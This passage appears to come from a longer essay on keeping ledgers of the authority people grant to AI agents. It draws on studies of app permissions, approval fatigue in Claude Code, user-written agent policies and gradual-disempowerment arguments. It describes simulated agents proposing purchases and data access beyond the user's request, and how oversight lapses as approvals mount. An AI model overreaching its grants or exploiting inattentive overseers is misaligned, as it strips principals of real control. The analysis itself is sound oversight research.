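Google's "Apps with access to your account" page is close to a list of standing grants. It shows which outside apps may, for example, edit a user's calendar or send email for her. For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021), Balash, Wu and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users about this access. Then 214 of them installed a browser extension that read their actual lists, which let the researchers compare what people remembered with what they had allowed.

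Among the 214 participants, 143 had given at least one app such access. They had six apps each on average, and one person had 49. When Balash and colleagues asked these 143 how often they reviewed the list, 80% answered "rarely" or "never", and 18% said they reviewed it monthly or yearly. People tend to exaggerate their good habits, so the true share of regular reviewers may be lower.

Their memories were poor too. Among those who returned for the second survey, 95 had said in the first that they had never given an app access or weren't sure, but the extension showed that 52 of them had. When the researchers showed people up to three of their own apps, a third had at least one they could not recall authorising. The age of the authorisation doesn't seem to explain this, since people recalled 74% of their newest apps and 81% of their oldest, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps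 they barely noticed the grant when they made it. One participant, asked what they had considered before giving access, replied, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." The owner's recall of five of her eight grants is roughly in line with these results.

After seeing their lists, 62 of the 143 wanted to remove at least one app. If regular reviewers were as likely as everyone else to have an unwanted app, 18% of the 62, or about 11 people, would have found theirs within a year without help. The real number is probably lower, since regular reviewers have presumably removed some unwanted apps already.

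Google's My Activity page records a user's searches, videos watched and places looked up, so it is closer to an action log than a ledger. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 153 US users whose accounts were all more than three years old. The page had existed since 2016, but only 36% said they had ever visited it.

An owner might open a ledger more often than this, because a bad entry could cost her money. She might also open it less often, because Google keeps its pages up to date automatically, whereas she would have to maintain a ledger herself unless her providers did it.

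Login data is better evidence than surveys because it records what people did. Olafsson and Pagel's *The Ostrich in Us* uses bank records to track when people check their accounts. People looked more often than usual when they had more cash and when income arrived. They looked less often once their balance fell below zero, and less still as their overdraft grew. Similarly, in *Attention Utility*, Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2024) found from a broker's login data that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their shares that they already know.

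People may have no reason to avoid a list of limits, since it is neither good news nor bad. But if the ledger also showed what each agent had spent, an owner who suspected that her stock agent had ordered too much might put off opening it when she most needed to. Since people may be more willing to look when they expect good news, her bookkeeper could show her the household ledger at those times. A bank that listed her agents' permissions in its app would do well to show them to her on payday, when she is likely to log in anyway.

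### Understanding what it lists

Most people who look at these pages say they help. Balash and colleagues had participants look at the list of apps for one minute. Afterwards, 95% agreed that it helped them understand which apps were linked to their accounts, and 93% that it helped them understand what those apps could access.

The answers to more detailed questions were less encouraging. Of the 143 people with apps, 49% were shown at least one app that they hadn't known could access their account data, and 31% were shown at least one permission that they weren't confident they understood. The least understood common permission let an app see the user's "personal info", and some participants complained that Google didn't specify what this covered. A ledger entry such as "Pay supplier invoices up to £500" is much clearer, so people should understand a well-written ledger better.

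Their concern didn't match the risk either. Participants worried most about apps seeing their personal information, and less about apps that could read and delete their email or change their calendars. Balash and colleagues suggest that people extended their trust in Google to other companies' apps. One participant reasoned, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google", although Google had no such partnership. The owner could easily make the same mistake with an agent that another company supplies through her accounting software.

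Looking at a record can also reassure people. Farke and colleagues asked participants how much Google's data collection worried them, sent them to their own My Activity pages for two minutes, and later asked again. Concern fell for 40% and rose for 15%. The study had no comparison group, so something else in the survey could have caused part of the change. Reassurance from a ledger is welcome only if the list is complete, because an owner who has just checked a ledger that omits the discount agent has less reason to look for it. In the study, 20% of participants suspected that Google was collecting more than the page showed.

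Even programmers may not be able to tell from a written permission what an agent is currently allowed to do. In the programming agent Claude Code, a user can write a rule that lets the agent run certain kinds of command without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a new default, auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules but leaves them in the settings file, and that they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. The file looks the same whether or not these rules are in force, so a ledger that copied it would also need to record the mode.

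Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 115 software practitioners how well they understood what their agents did. Most (73.0%) believed they understood fully, but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. In longer interviews with 18 practitioners, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. Several could follow what they saw the agent do but not what happened behind the scenes. A ledger would only partly help, because it lists what an agent may do but not how the agent decides.

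### Noticing an unwanted entry

The largest test of whether people notice a dangerous request comes from Anthropic, which published it to justify auto mode. Claude Code used to ask for approval before each command by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are routine and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89%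 of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have affected them, and they may have been less careful than usual. That doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. But people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

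People give more favorable accounts of their own reading. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These volunteers may be more conscientious than Anthropic's testers, so the two results don't contradict each other, but how carefully a principal says she reads is weak evidence of what she would catch.

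Careful checking may not be enough if nothing looks wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes it failed visibly. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects, while feeling highly confident, because their checks were too general to reveal the problem or they misread the evidence. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking.

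Most unwanted entries in a ledger would be hard to notice. A refund limit of £500 that should be £50 looks like any other limit, and nothing fails until someone asks for a large refund. Better presentation may not solve this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the summaries that agents write of their own work, cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

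Experienced users may compensate in part by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Their rate of interrupting Claude Code rises with experience from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of Anthropic's study. This kind of monitoring suits an agent at work, but nothing unusual happens to a ledger entry that would draw attention to it.

#### People who wrote their own rules

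Most participants in these studies of agents were programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry, as the firm's owner does. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar tasks and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

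One group of 34 decided on every action. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. A third group had software that approved some actions and referred the rest to them. In a ledger, "allow" would be a standing grant, "never" would be an exclusion, and "ask" would leave each decision to the principal. Of the second group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

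The table shows how many people approved each unrequested action when the agent asked them.

| Action beyond the user's request | People who decided on every action | People who had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
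| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |

Overall, people who had set rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. Part of the gap could come from who was asked, since people who had chosen "never" for private information weren't asked about it, leaving less cautious people to answer. But this can't fully explain the gap for the lounge pass. Even if all four people who hadn't chosen "ask" for spending had refused it, 19 of 35 (54%) would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action.

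Writing rules may have made people feel protected, so that they looked less closely at each request. Yan didn't test that explanation, and the two groups reported similar feelings of control. Some participants joined the rule-setting group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. An approval also isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone might want the insurance. The safest conclusion for a ledger is that a principal who has written down her limits may still not notice when an agent asks to exceed them.

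Programmers who face many more requests write far more standing grants. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands without a request. Most of these rules were so broad that in practice they allowed almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched off requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Each click creates a standing grant that the user may never see again.

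*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study of how experience changes people's use of the agent, includes the company's caveat that the default required approval of every action. Part of the shift towards automatic approval may be people setting the product up as they wanted it from the start. A ledger that recorded reasons would show which grants were considered choices and which were attempts to stop the approval requests.

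### Withdrawing the grant

The evidence is least certain on how many people withdraw a grant after noticing it. After seeing their lists of apps, 105 of the 214 people in the study by Balash and colleagues said they would change a setting, and 76 described removing at least one app. The researchers did not check what participants later did, and they treat such intentions as an upper limit because participants may give the answer they think a researcher wants. In the My Activity study, 37% said they would not change any settings and another 26% weren't sure.

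People mainly wanted to withdraw access they no longer used. The odds that they wanted to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if they had used it in the past month, and also about one-sixth as high if they found its access beneficial. So the owner would probably remove forgotten grants, such as the one she gave the courier agent for the Christmas rush. But a useful grant can still be too wide. Her invoice agent saves her Friday afternoons, and until the accountant asked, it could also have paid out £20,000 in a typical month. If she judged grants only by whether she used them, she would have left this one unchanged.

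She needs a way to narrow that grant. Google's page let users remove an app's access entirely but not reduce it, though 27 participants wanted to take away a particular permission and keep the app. An owner with the same choice might keep an invoice agent with no monthly limit because she would otherwise have to pay every bill herself. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and compared them with five commercial agents. They found sizable gaps in user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

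Some people also think they have withdrawn access when they haven't. Several participants were surprised to find that an app they had deleted from their phones could still use their Google accounts. The owner could likewise cancel her subscription to a chat tool without realizing that it still has access to her customers' orders. A ledger could help by keeping the entry open until someone has checked each place where the permission exists.

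### Reviews inside organisations

Large organisations often require managers to consult the record through access reviews, in which they periodically confirm or withdraw existing permissions. Managers may still open the record without reading it. A manager with 200 permissions to confirm in a morning is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers late in a session. If her attention declines as theirs did, she will give the entries at the end of the list little scrutiny, and the organisation will still have a complete set of confirmations. This is an inference from a different task, and a manager who knows her staff may spot a strange permission more easily than a tester spots a strange command.

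The failures in earlier cases are consistent with this, although they are too few and too extreme to show how common it is. Some officers at the roads agency in New South Wales signed without looking at the bids, and councillors in Leeds stopped voting on their whole scheme of delegation. Monthly digests of officers' decisions carry a similar risk, because a council can send them to every councillor without finding out whether anyone opens them.

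Agents may make reviews harder by increasing the number of permissions to check. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks. This is a customer's story in a vendor's announcement, but it is plausible that employees with too many things to confirm will look for a way to avoid confirming any of them.

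### Reminders, lists of changes and required decisions

A reminder can help only by getting people to open the ledger. Of the 214 Google users, 55% chose a monthly email reminder and 37% a yearly one. Over 70% also planned to review their apps within six months. They said this minutes after a researcher had made them look at the list, and the plan looks optimistic given that only 18% had been reviewing it at least once a year. Balash and colleagues sent no reminders, so the study doesn't show whether reminders would have worked.

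If five providers each emailed the owner a reminder once a month, she would get 60 a year and would probably start deleting them unread. One ledger covering all five could send 12. Emailing her only when something needs her attention might work even better, which is a reason to tell her about changes.

A list of changes should make new entries easier to notice, because a new discount agent stands out more as the only item in an email than as the seventh line in a full list. This is an untested inference from how readily people in the programming study noticed visible failures. People seem to want such a list. When Balash and colleagues asked those who planned another review what they would look for, 22 mentioned new apps and another 22 mentioned changes, including apps that had gained more access without notifying them.

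But the most common answer, from 43 people, was apps they no longer used. A list of changes would hide these, because an unused permission never changes. An owner who read only the changes would see the Christmas courier grant once, in October, and never again. The ledger would need a second list, which must come from an action log, of grants that no agent has used for, say, three months. Similarly, nineteen of Google's users asked to see when each app had last been used or had last taken data.

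Everyone has to answer a required decision, even people who would ignore a reminder. In the Google study, 91% of users were willing to reapprove their apps at least once a year. Evidence from Claude Code suggests that such decisions should be rare. Users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Plans probably deserve rejection more often, since a user can dislike a harmless plan. Still, a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so a person can disagree with it without knowing what a command does. A ledger entry is more like a plan in this respect.

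The owner would have nine decisions to make a year, one for each entry, which she could manage in one sitting. A firm with 400 entries would need to spread the decisions out or ask only about entries that could do serious harm. Balash and colleagues suggest asking users to review a single app at a time. Practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues already seem to give riskier requests more attention. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect.

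As the skipped annual vote in Leeds showed, a required decision needs a consequence for anyone who misses it. If grants expire, an owner who ignores the ledger ends up with fewer agents and finds out when the candles run out. Balash and colleagues recommend a form of expiry for apps that nobody has used recently, and note that Facebook introduced periodic expiry after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app collected data on millions of people. Expiry works best for unused grants, since ending them does almost no harm. Ending the stock agent's authority while the owner is on holiday could cost her a week's sales, so she might prefer that it ask a colleague instead.

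Software companies can also set defaults that give agents more freedom. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it automatically switched users on its individual and team plans to that mode if they had never chosen a setting. Those who had chosen one might be asked once whether to switch. Anthropic has evidence that the change made users safer, at least compared with people who approve by reflex. But if a principal never opens her settings, the agent can now do more without asking her.

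Planted mistakes could test how closely the owner reads her ledger, as well as the credit agent's advice. Her accountant could add a false entry, such as permission for the courier agent to spend £3,000, without changing any real setting, and see whether she queries it at her next review. If she doesn't, he learns that opening the ledger each month isn't enough to catch errors, and he can correct the entry the same day. A company could add a few invented permissions to each access review and compare the shares that managers catch at the top and bottom of the list.

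## Whether a ledger that is read keeps the principal in control

The small firm's accountant needs a ledger only to find out what the agents may do. A more ambitious claim is that a principal who reads her ledger stays in control of how much she delegates. The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody records every standing grant.
2. The principal reads the record.
3. She understands it.
4. She can withdraw a grant.
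5. She will withdraw grants when their total is unwelcome.

If all five conditions hold, the principal soon withdraws any authority she doesn't want to give. There is reason to doubt the first three, because ledgers miss authority that comes from habit or from combined grants, and most people seldom review similar lists. But even if the firm's owner has a complete ledger, reads it every month and understands each line, she could lose control because withdrawing a grant would be too expensive or disruptive, or because she no longer minds how much authority she has given in total.

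### Switching an agent off and doing its work

The owner can switch off her email agent in a minute, but somebody then has to answer 400 emails a month, which is 40 hours of work at six minutes each. If a part-time assistant used to do this and she didn't replace him when he left, she still has the right to withdraw the agent's authority but has nobody to take over the work. Her ledger wouldn't show this, because its withdrawal field explains only how to stop the agent.

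Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction about whole societies in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that delegating to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. The shop owner still has her decision rights but no longer has an alternative to the system.

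*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses its people, they get less practice at judgement, which makes it seem rational to bypass them again. This is a theoretical argument about future governments, with no measurements behind it. Delegation could have the opposite effect in a small firm, where an owner who no longer answers routine email might get better at handling difficult customers.

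### Taking back probation in England and Wales

Public outsourcing shows what withdrawing delegated authority can cost, because auditors publish the figures. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the delegates were companies. *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, describes how the Ministry of Justice dissolved 35 probation trusts and created 21 companies to supervise low- and medium-risk offenders in the community. A public service kept the high-risk cases. In February 2015 the ministry transferred the companies to eight mainly private suppliers, under contracts to 2021–22.

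The ministry knew what it had delegated, to whom and until when, and it received regular results, although the auditors thought the contracts did not specify the work in enough detail. By September 2018 the companies were meeting an average of 53% of their quarterly targets. They had bid expecting £269 million in profit but faced combined losses of £294 million over the life of the contracts. In July 2018 the justice secretary announced that the contracts would end in December 2020, 14 months early.

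The auditors estimated that that agreement cost at least £171 million. The largest part, £114.8 million, came from limiting what the companies would owe under a scheme that tied their pay to reoffending rates. Another £43 million paid for more help for people leaving prison, rather than for ending the contracts. Including earlier attempts to rescue the contracts, the extra cost was at least £467 million. The ministry still expected to pay at most £2.3 billion in total, down from its original projection of £3.7 billion, because the companies had received far less work than forecast.

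The service returned fully to public control in June 2021, almost three years after the announcement. By then the original contracts had only about eight months left.

The Probation Service didn't recover quickly. According to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), the service met 50% of its targets in the first nine months after reunification and 26% in 2024–25, though the number of targets had risen from 16 to 27. It had 79% of the qualified probation officers it needed. The share of staff with four years' experience or less rose from 28% to 38% between March 2021 and March 2025. The agency running the service also found that it had underestimated the staff needed to supervise offenders by about a third, or some 5,400 full-time posts.

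This does not prove that outsourcing destroyed the skills or that reunification was a mistake, because the public half of the service was already short of about 930 staff in 2018, and the pandemic and crowded prisons added to its work. But a principal can withdraw a delegation completely and still struggle to do the work, and a ledger would not have shown the ministry how many people it would need.

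In 2022, Barnet Council in north London voted to end a ten-year contract with the outsourcing company Capita. Most of the services, including highways and planning, were due to return to the council the following year. The council extended the contracts for IT, customer services, and revenue and benefits to 2026 because moving them immediately would be complicated and costly, according to Computer Weekly's *Barnet Council to bring work outsourced to Capita back in house*. *London council votes to end mass-outsourcing by 2026* (Sharman, 2022) reports that the delay would avoid redundancies and save £254,000. The grants of authority that are hardest to withdraw can therefore last longest, even when the principal has decided to end them all.

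APSE, a British association concerned with council services, warns that heavy reliance on such contracts may have reduced councils' own capacity. It also gives examples of councils that rebuilt it. APSE promotes bringing services in-house, so its examples probably lean towards successes, but they suggest that councils can regain lost capacity.

Withdrawing authority from an AI agent would be easier in some ways than withdrawing it from a contractor. The owner pays a monthly subscription and would owe no termination fee. If she dislikes one company's agent, she can try another's, and the ledger would give her a description of the job. But when a public body ends a contract, it may be able to take on the contractor's employees, and an owner who cancels a subscription has no employees to take on.

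The ledger can help with part of this problem if each entry also names who would take over the work and when that person last did it. For the email agent, the owner would have to write "nobody", which is more useful to her than instructions for turning it off. She could also have her bookkeeper do each agent's job for a day or two every year, which would help prepare her for a provider going out of business. When the owner of three of the probation companies went into administration in February 2019, the ministry used its contingency plan to move their staff and services to another company.

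### When competitors keep delegating

Even with a capable assistant ready to take over, the owner might not be able to afford to withdraw the agent's authority. Suppose she and a rival shop both use agents to sell to customers at night, and neither likes it. The profits below are invented.

| | Rival has no night agent | Rival has a night agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner has no night agent** | Each makes £3,000 a month | Owner makes £2,000, rival £3,600 |
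| **Owner has a night agent** | Owner makes £3,600, rival £2,000 | Each makes £2,800 |

If both shops withdrew their agents, each would be £200 a month better off. But if the owner alone withdraws hers, her profit falls from £2,800 to £2,000, and her rival is in the same position. So both could read perfect ledgers every morning and still keep the agents.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that something like this could happen to a whole civilisation without any AI system seizing power. In this scenario, companies replace workers and managers with AI, AI produces more of the culture that people consume, and governments come to rely on AI for administration. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed their citizens' work, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over the work. Losses in one area also speed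 up losses in another, since economic power shapes politics and culture. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

A ledger may miss the total that matters, because it covers only one firm. A thousand shop owners might each be happy with the modest grants they have made, and together those grants might leave most of a city's purchasing to agents from two providers. No shop's ledger would show that. A public body could publish counts of grants by type and provider, but it would need reports from the providers, which no law yet requires.

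In his rough notes *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Davidson disputes how far the process would go. He thinks the convincing versions either depend on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue something other than what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI were aligned. Those leaders are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and use AI to help them reach agreements. They would also have time to respond to a gradual problem. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

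A defender of the thesis could answer that a principal can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say over the money. A ledger kept for him could correctly list him as principal without showing who decides. But the example gives the thesis only limited support, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have missed.

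Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the different objection that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points to the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters' union, which went on strike and demanded rules on AI. He considers scenarios implausible if they include feedback that speeds up delegation but none that slows it. He admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, so an organisation that tries to take authority back may meet resistance from its own staff.

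Both replies weaken the thesis as a forecast, but they rely on people acting together. Davidson expects a small group of leaders to coordinate, and Jedlička expects movements and unions to push back. Neither gives a shopkeeper a reason to withdraw her night agent on her own. Her ledger would matter more if a rule applied to every shop, or if her employees could bargain over the decisions it lists.

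### Whether the principal will object to the total

A principal's view of how much delegated authority is too much can change as the total changes. Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, people come to accept that AI systems sometimes follow their own preferences. They choose assistants that play down the risks, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. They could all read an accurate ledger and not want to change anything.

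But a growing total isn't always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI chat assistants, argues that deferring to AI is neither harmful in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. It matters, among other things, whether deferring distorts the person's view of reality or leads her to judgements that aren't authentically hers. Davidson goes further, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how flawed human decisions are. An owner whose agents run the shop better than she did, and who knows it, may be right to leave them alone.

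She can tell a considered change of mind from slow drift by writing down in advance what she would find unwelcome. On 2 March 2026, she capped invoice payments at £5,000 a month. Her agents could also spend about £900 on subscriptions, £1,500 on refunds and £2,000 on couriers, so they could pay out about £9,400 in a typical month. Suppose she had written at the top of the ledger that this total must stay below £15,000. Raising the invoice cap to £12,000 in April would have broken that limit by taking the total to £16,400. She might have had a good reason to allow it, but she would have had to change the limit and date the change.

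This works only if she sets the limit before she needs it and doesn't raise it by habit. She also has to want to be held to an earlier decision, and no record can make her want that.

### How a ledger might do harm

A ledger may reassure its reader more than it should. An owner without one at least knows that she doesn't know what her agents may do, but a ledger may lead her to stop worrying about a grant that it omits, or to assume from clear withdrawal instructions that she could manage without the agent. The best reply is that people without a record don't seem especially watchful, since the owner had forgotten three of her eight grants. A ledger can also state its limits, such as "last checked against the bank on 30 June; browser agents not checked", but some risk of false reassurance remains because a reader may skip that line.

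Good records might also encourage people to delegate more, because a new grant feels safer when each one has a limit, a date and an off switch. The higher approval rate among Yan's rule-writers is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. A supporter of ledgers can reply that they are meant to make delegation safer, and that the owner's firm may run less risk overall with twenty limited grants than with eight vague ones. That is a good answer for money, which she can total and cap, but a weaker one for skills, because each new grant may leave one more job that nobody at the firm remembers how to do.

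The record could also shift blame onto a principal who "knew". Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control are placed in a chain of decisions merely to absorb the liability. An employee who confirms 200 permissions in a morning would be easy to blame for any one of them, because her employer and the agent's provider could both point to her signature.

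The same record can protect her. In the case of the £75 refund, the recorded limit of £50 was evidence that the provider's software was at fault, not her. If an entry also records that a grant arrived as a default, or that the reviewer had no power to change it, investigators can see who did have a choice. Some blame is fair, though, and an owner who knew for a year that her invoice agent had no monthly cap deserves more of it than one whose provider never told her.

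Worse, a principal might avoid keeping a ledger so that she can later say she didn't know. Courts, insurers and regulators could remove that incentive by asking what she could reasonably have found out and refusing to accept a missing record as an excuse.

The danger from thieves is the easiest of these to reduce. A fraudster who saw the owner's ledger would learn her limits, but limits shouldn't depend on secrecy. The hospital manager in Essex knew his limit because he worked there, and he stayed below it. The owner can still keep exact sums out of any copy that leaves the firm. A household's ledger may reveal private matters, and better-designed limits would not prevent the harm of disclosing them.

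### A ledger that nobody opens until something goes wrong

A ledger does not limit what its owner delegates if she never reads it, but it could still help whoever has to work out what happened after a loss. Barnet Council's *Financial controls* describes the council's review of how a fraud had been possible in work it had outsourced to Capita. The review found too few financial controls in the outsourced services and too little oversight by the council. The council and Capita then tightened controls over payments and revised their schemes of delegation. Reviewers of such a fraud need to know who could authorise a payment on the day it went out, which is hard to establish from memory.

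Saving time is a weak reason for a small firm to keep such a record. If keeping the ledger takes an hour a month and reconstructing the grants after an incident would take 60 hours, the ledger saves time only if incidents happen more than once every five years. The stronger reason is that some facts may be impossible to reconstruct, such as an old limit that nobody wrote down before changing it.

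An unread ledger is also likely to be out of date, because nobody corrects it. Entries that providers write automatically would reduce this problem. Even a neglected record can be informative if it has dates. For example, the outdated delegations at the roads agency in New South Wales helped investigators see who had apparently been approving contracts without authority.

Successors may gain the most from a ledger, because they can't ask the person who made the grants. If the owner falls ill or sells the firm, someone else takes over agents that are still paying bills and promising refunds in the firm's name. Without a ledger, the successor would have to find each agent, learn why it exists and decide whether to keep it. Even a rough list of grants, reasons and withdrawal steps would let her stop the agents she doesn't want on her first day.
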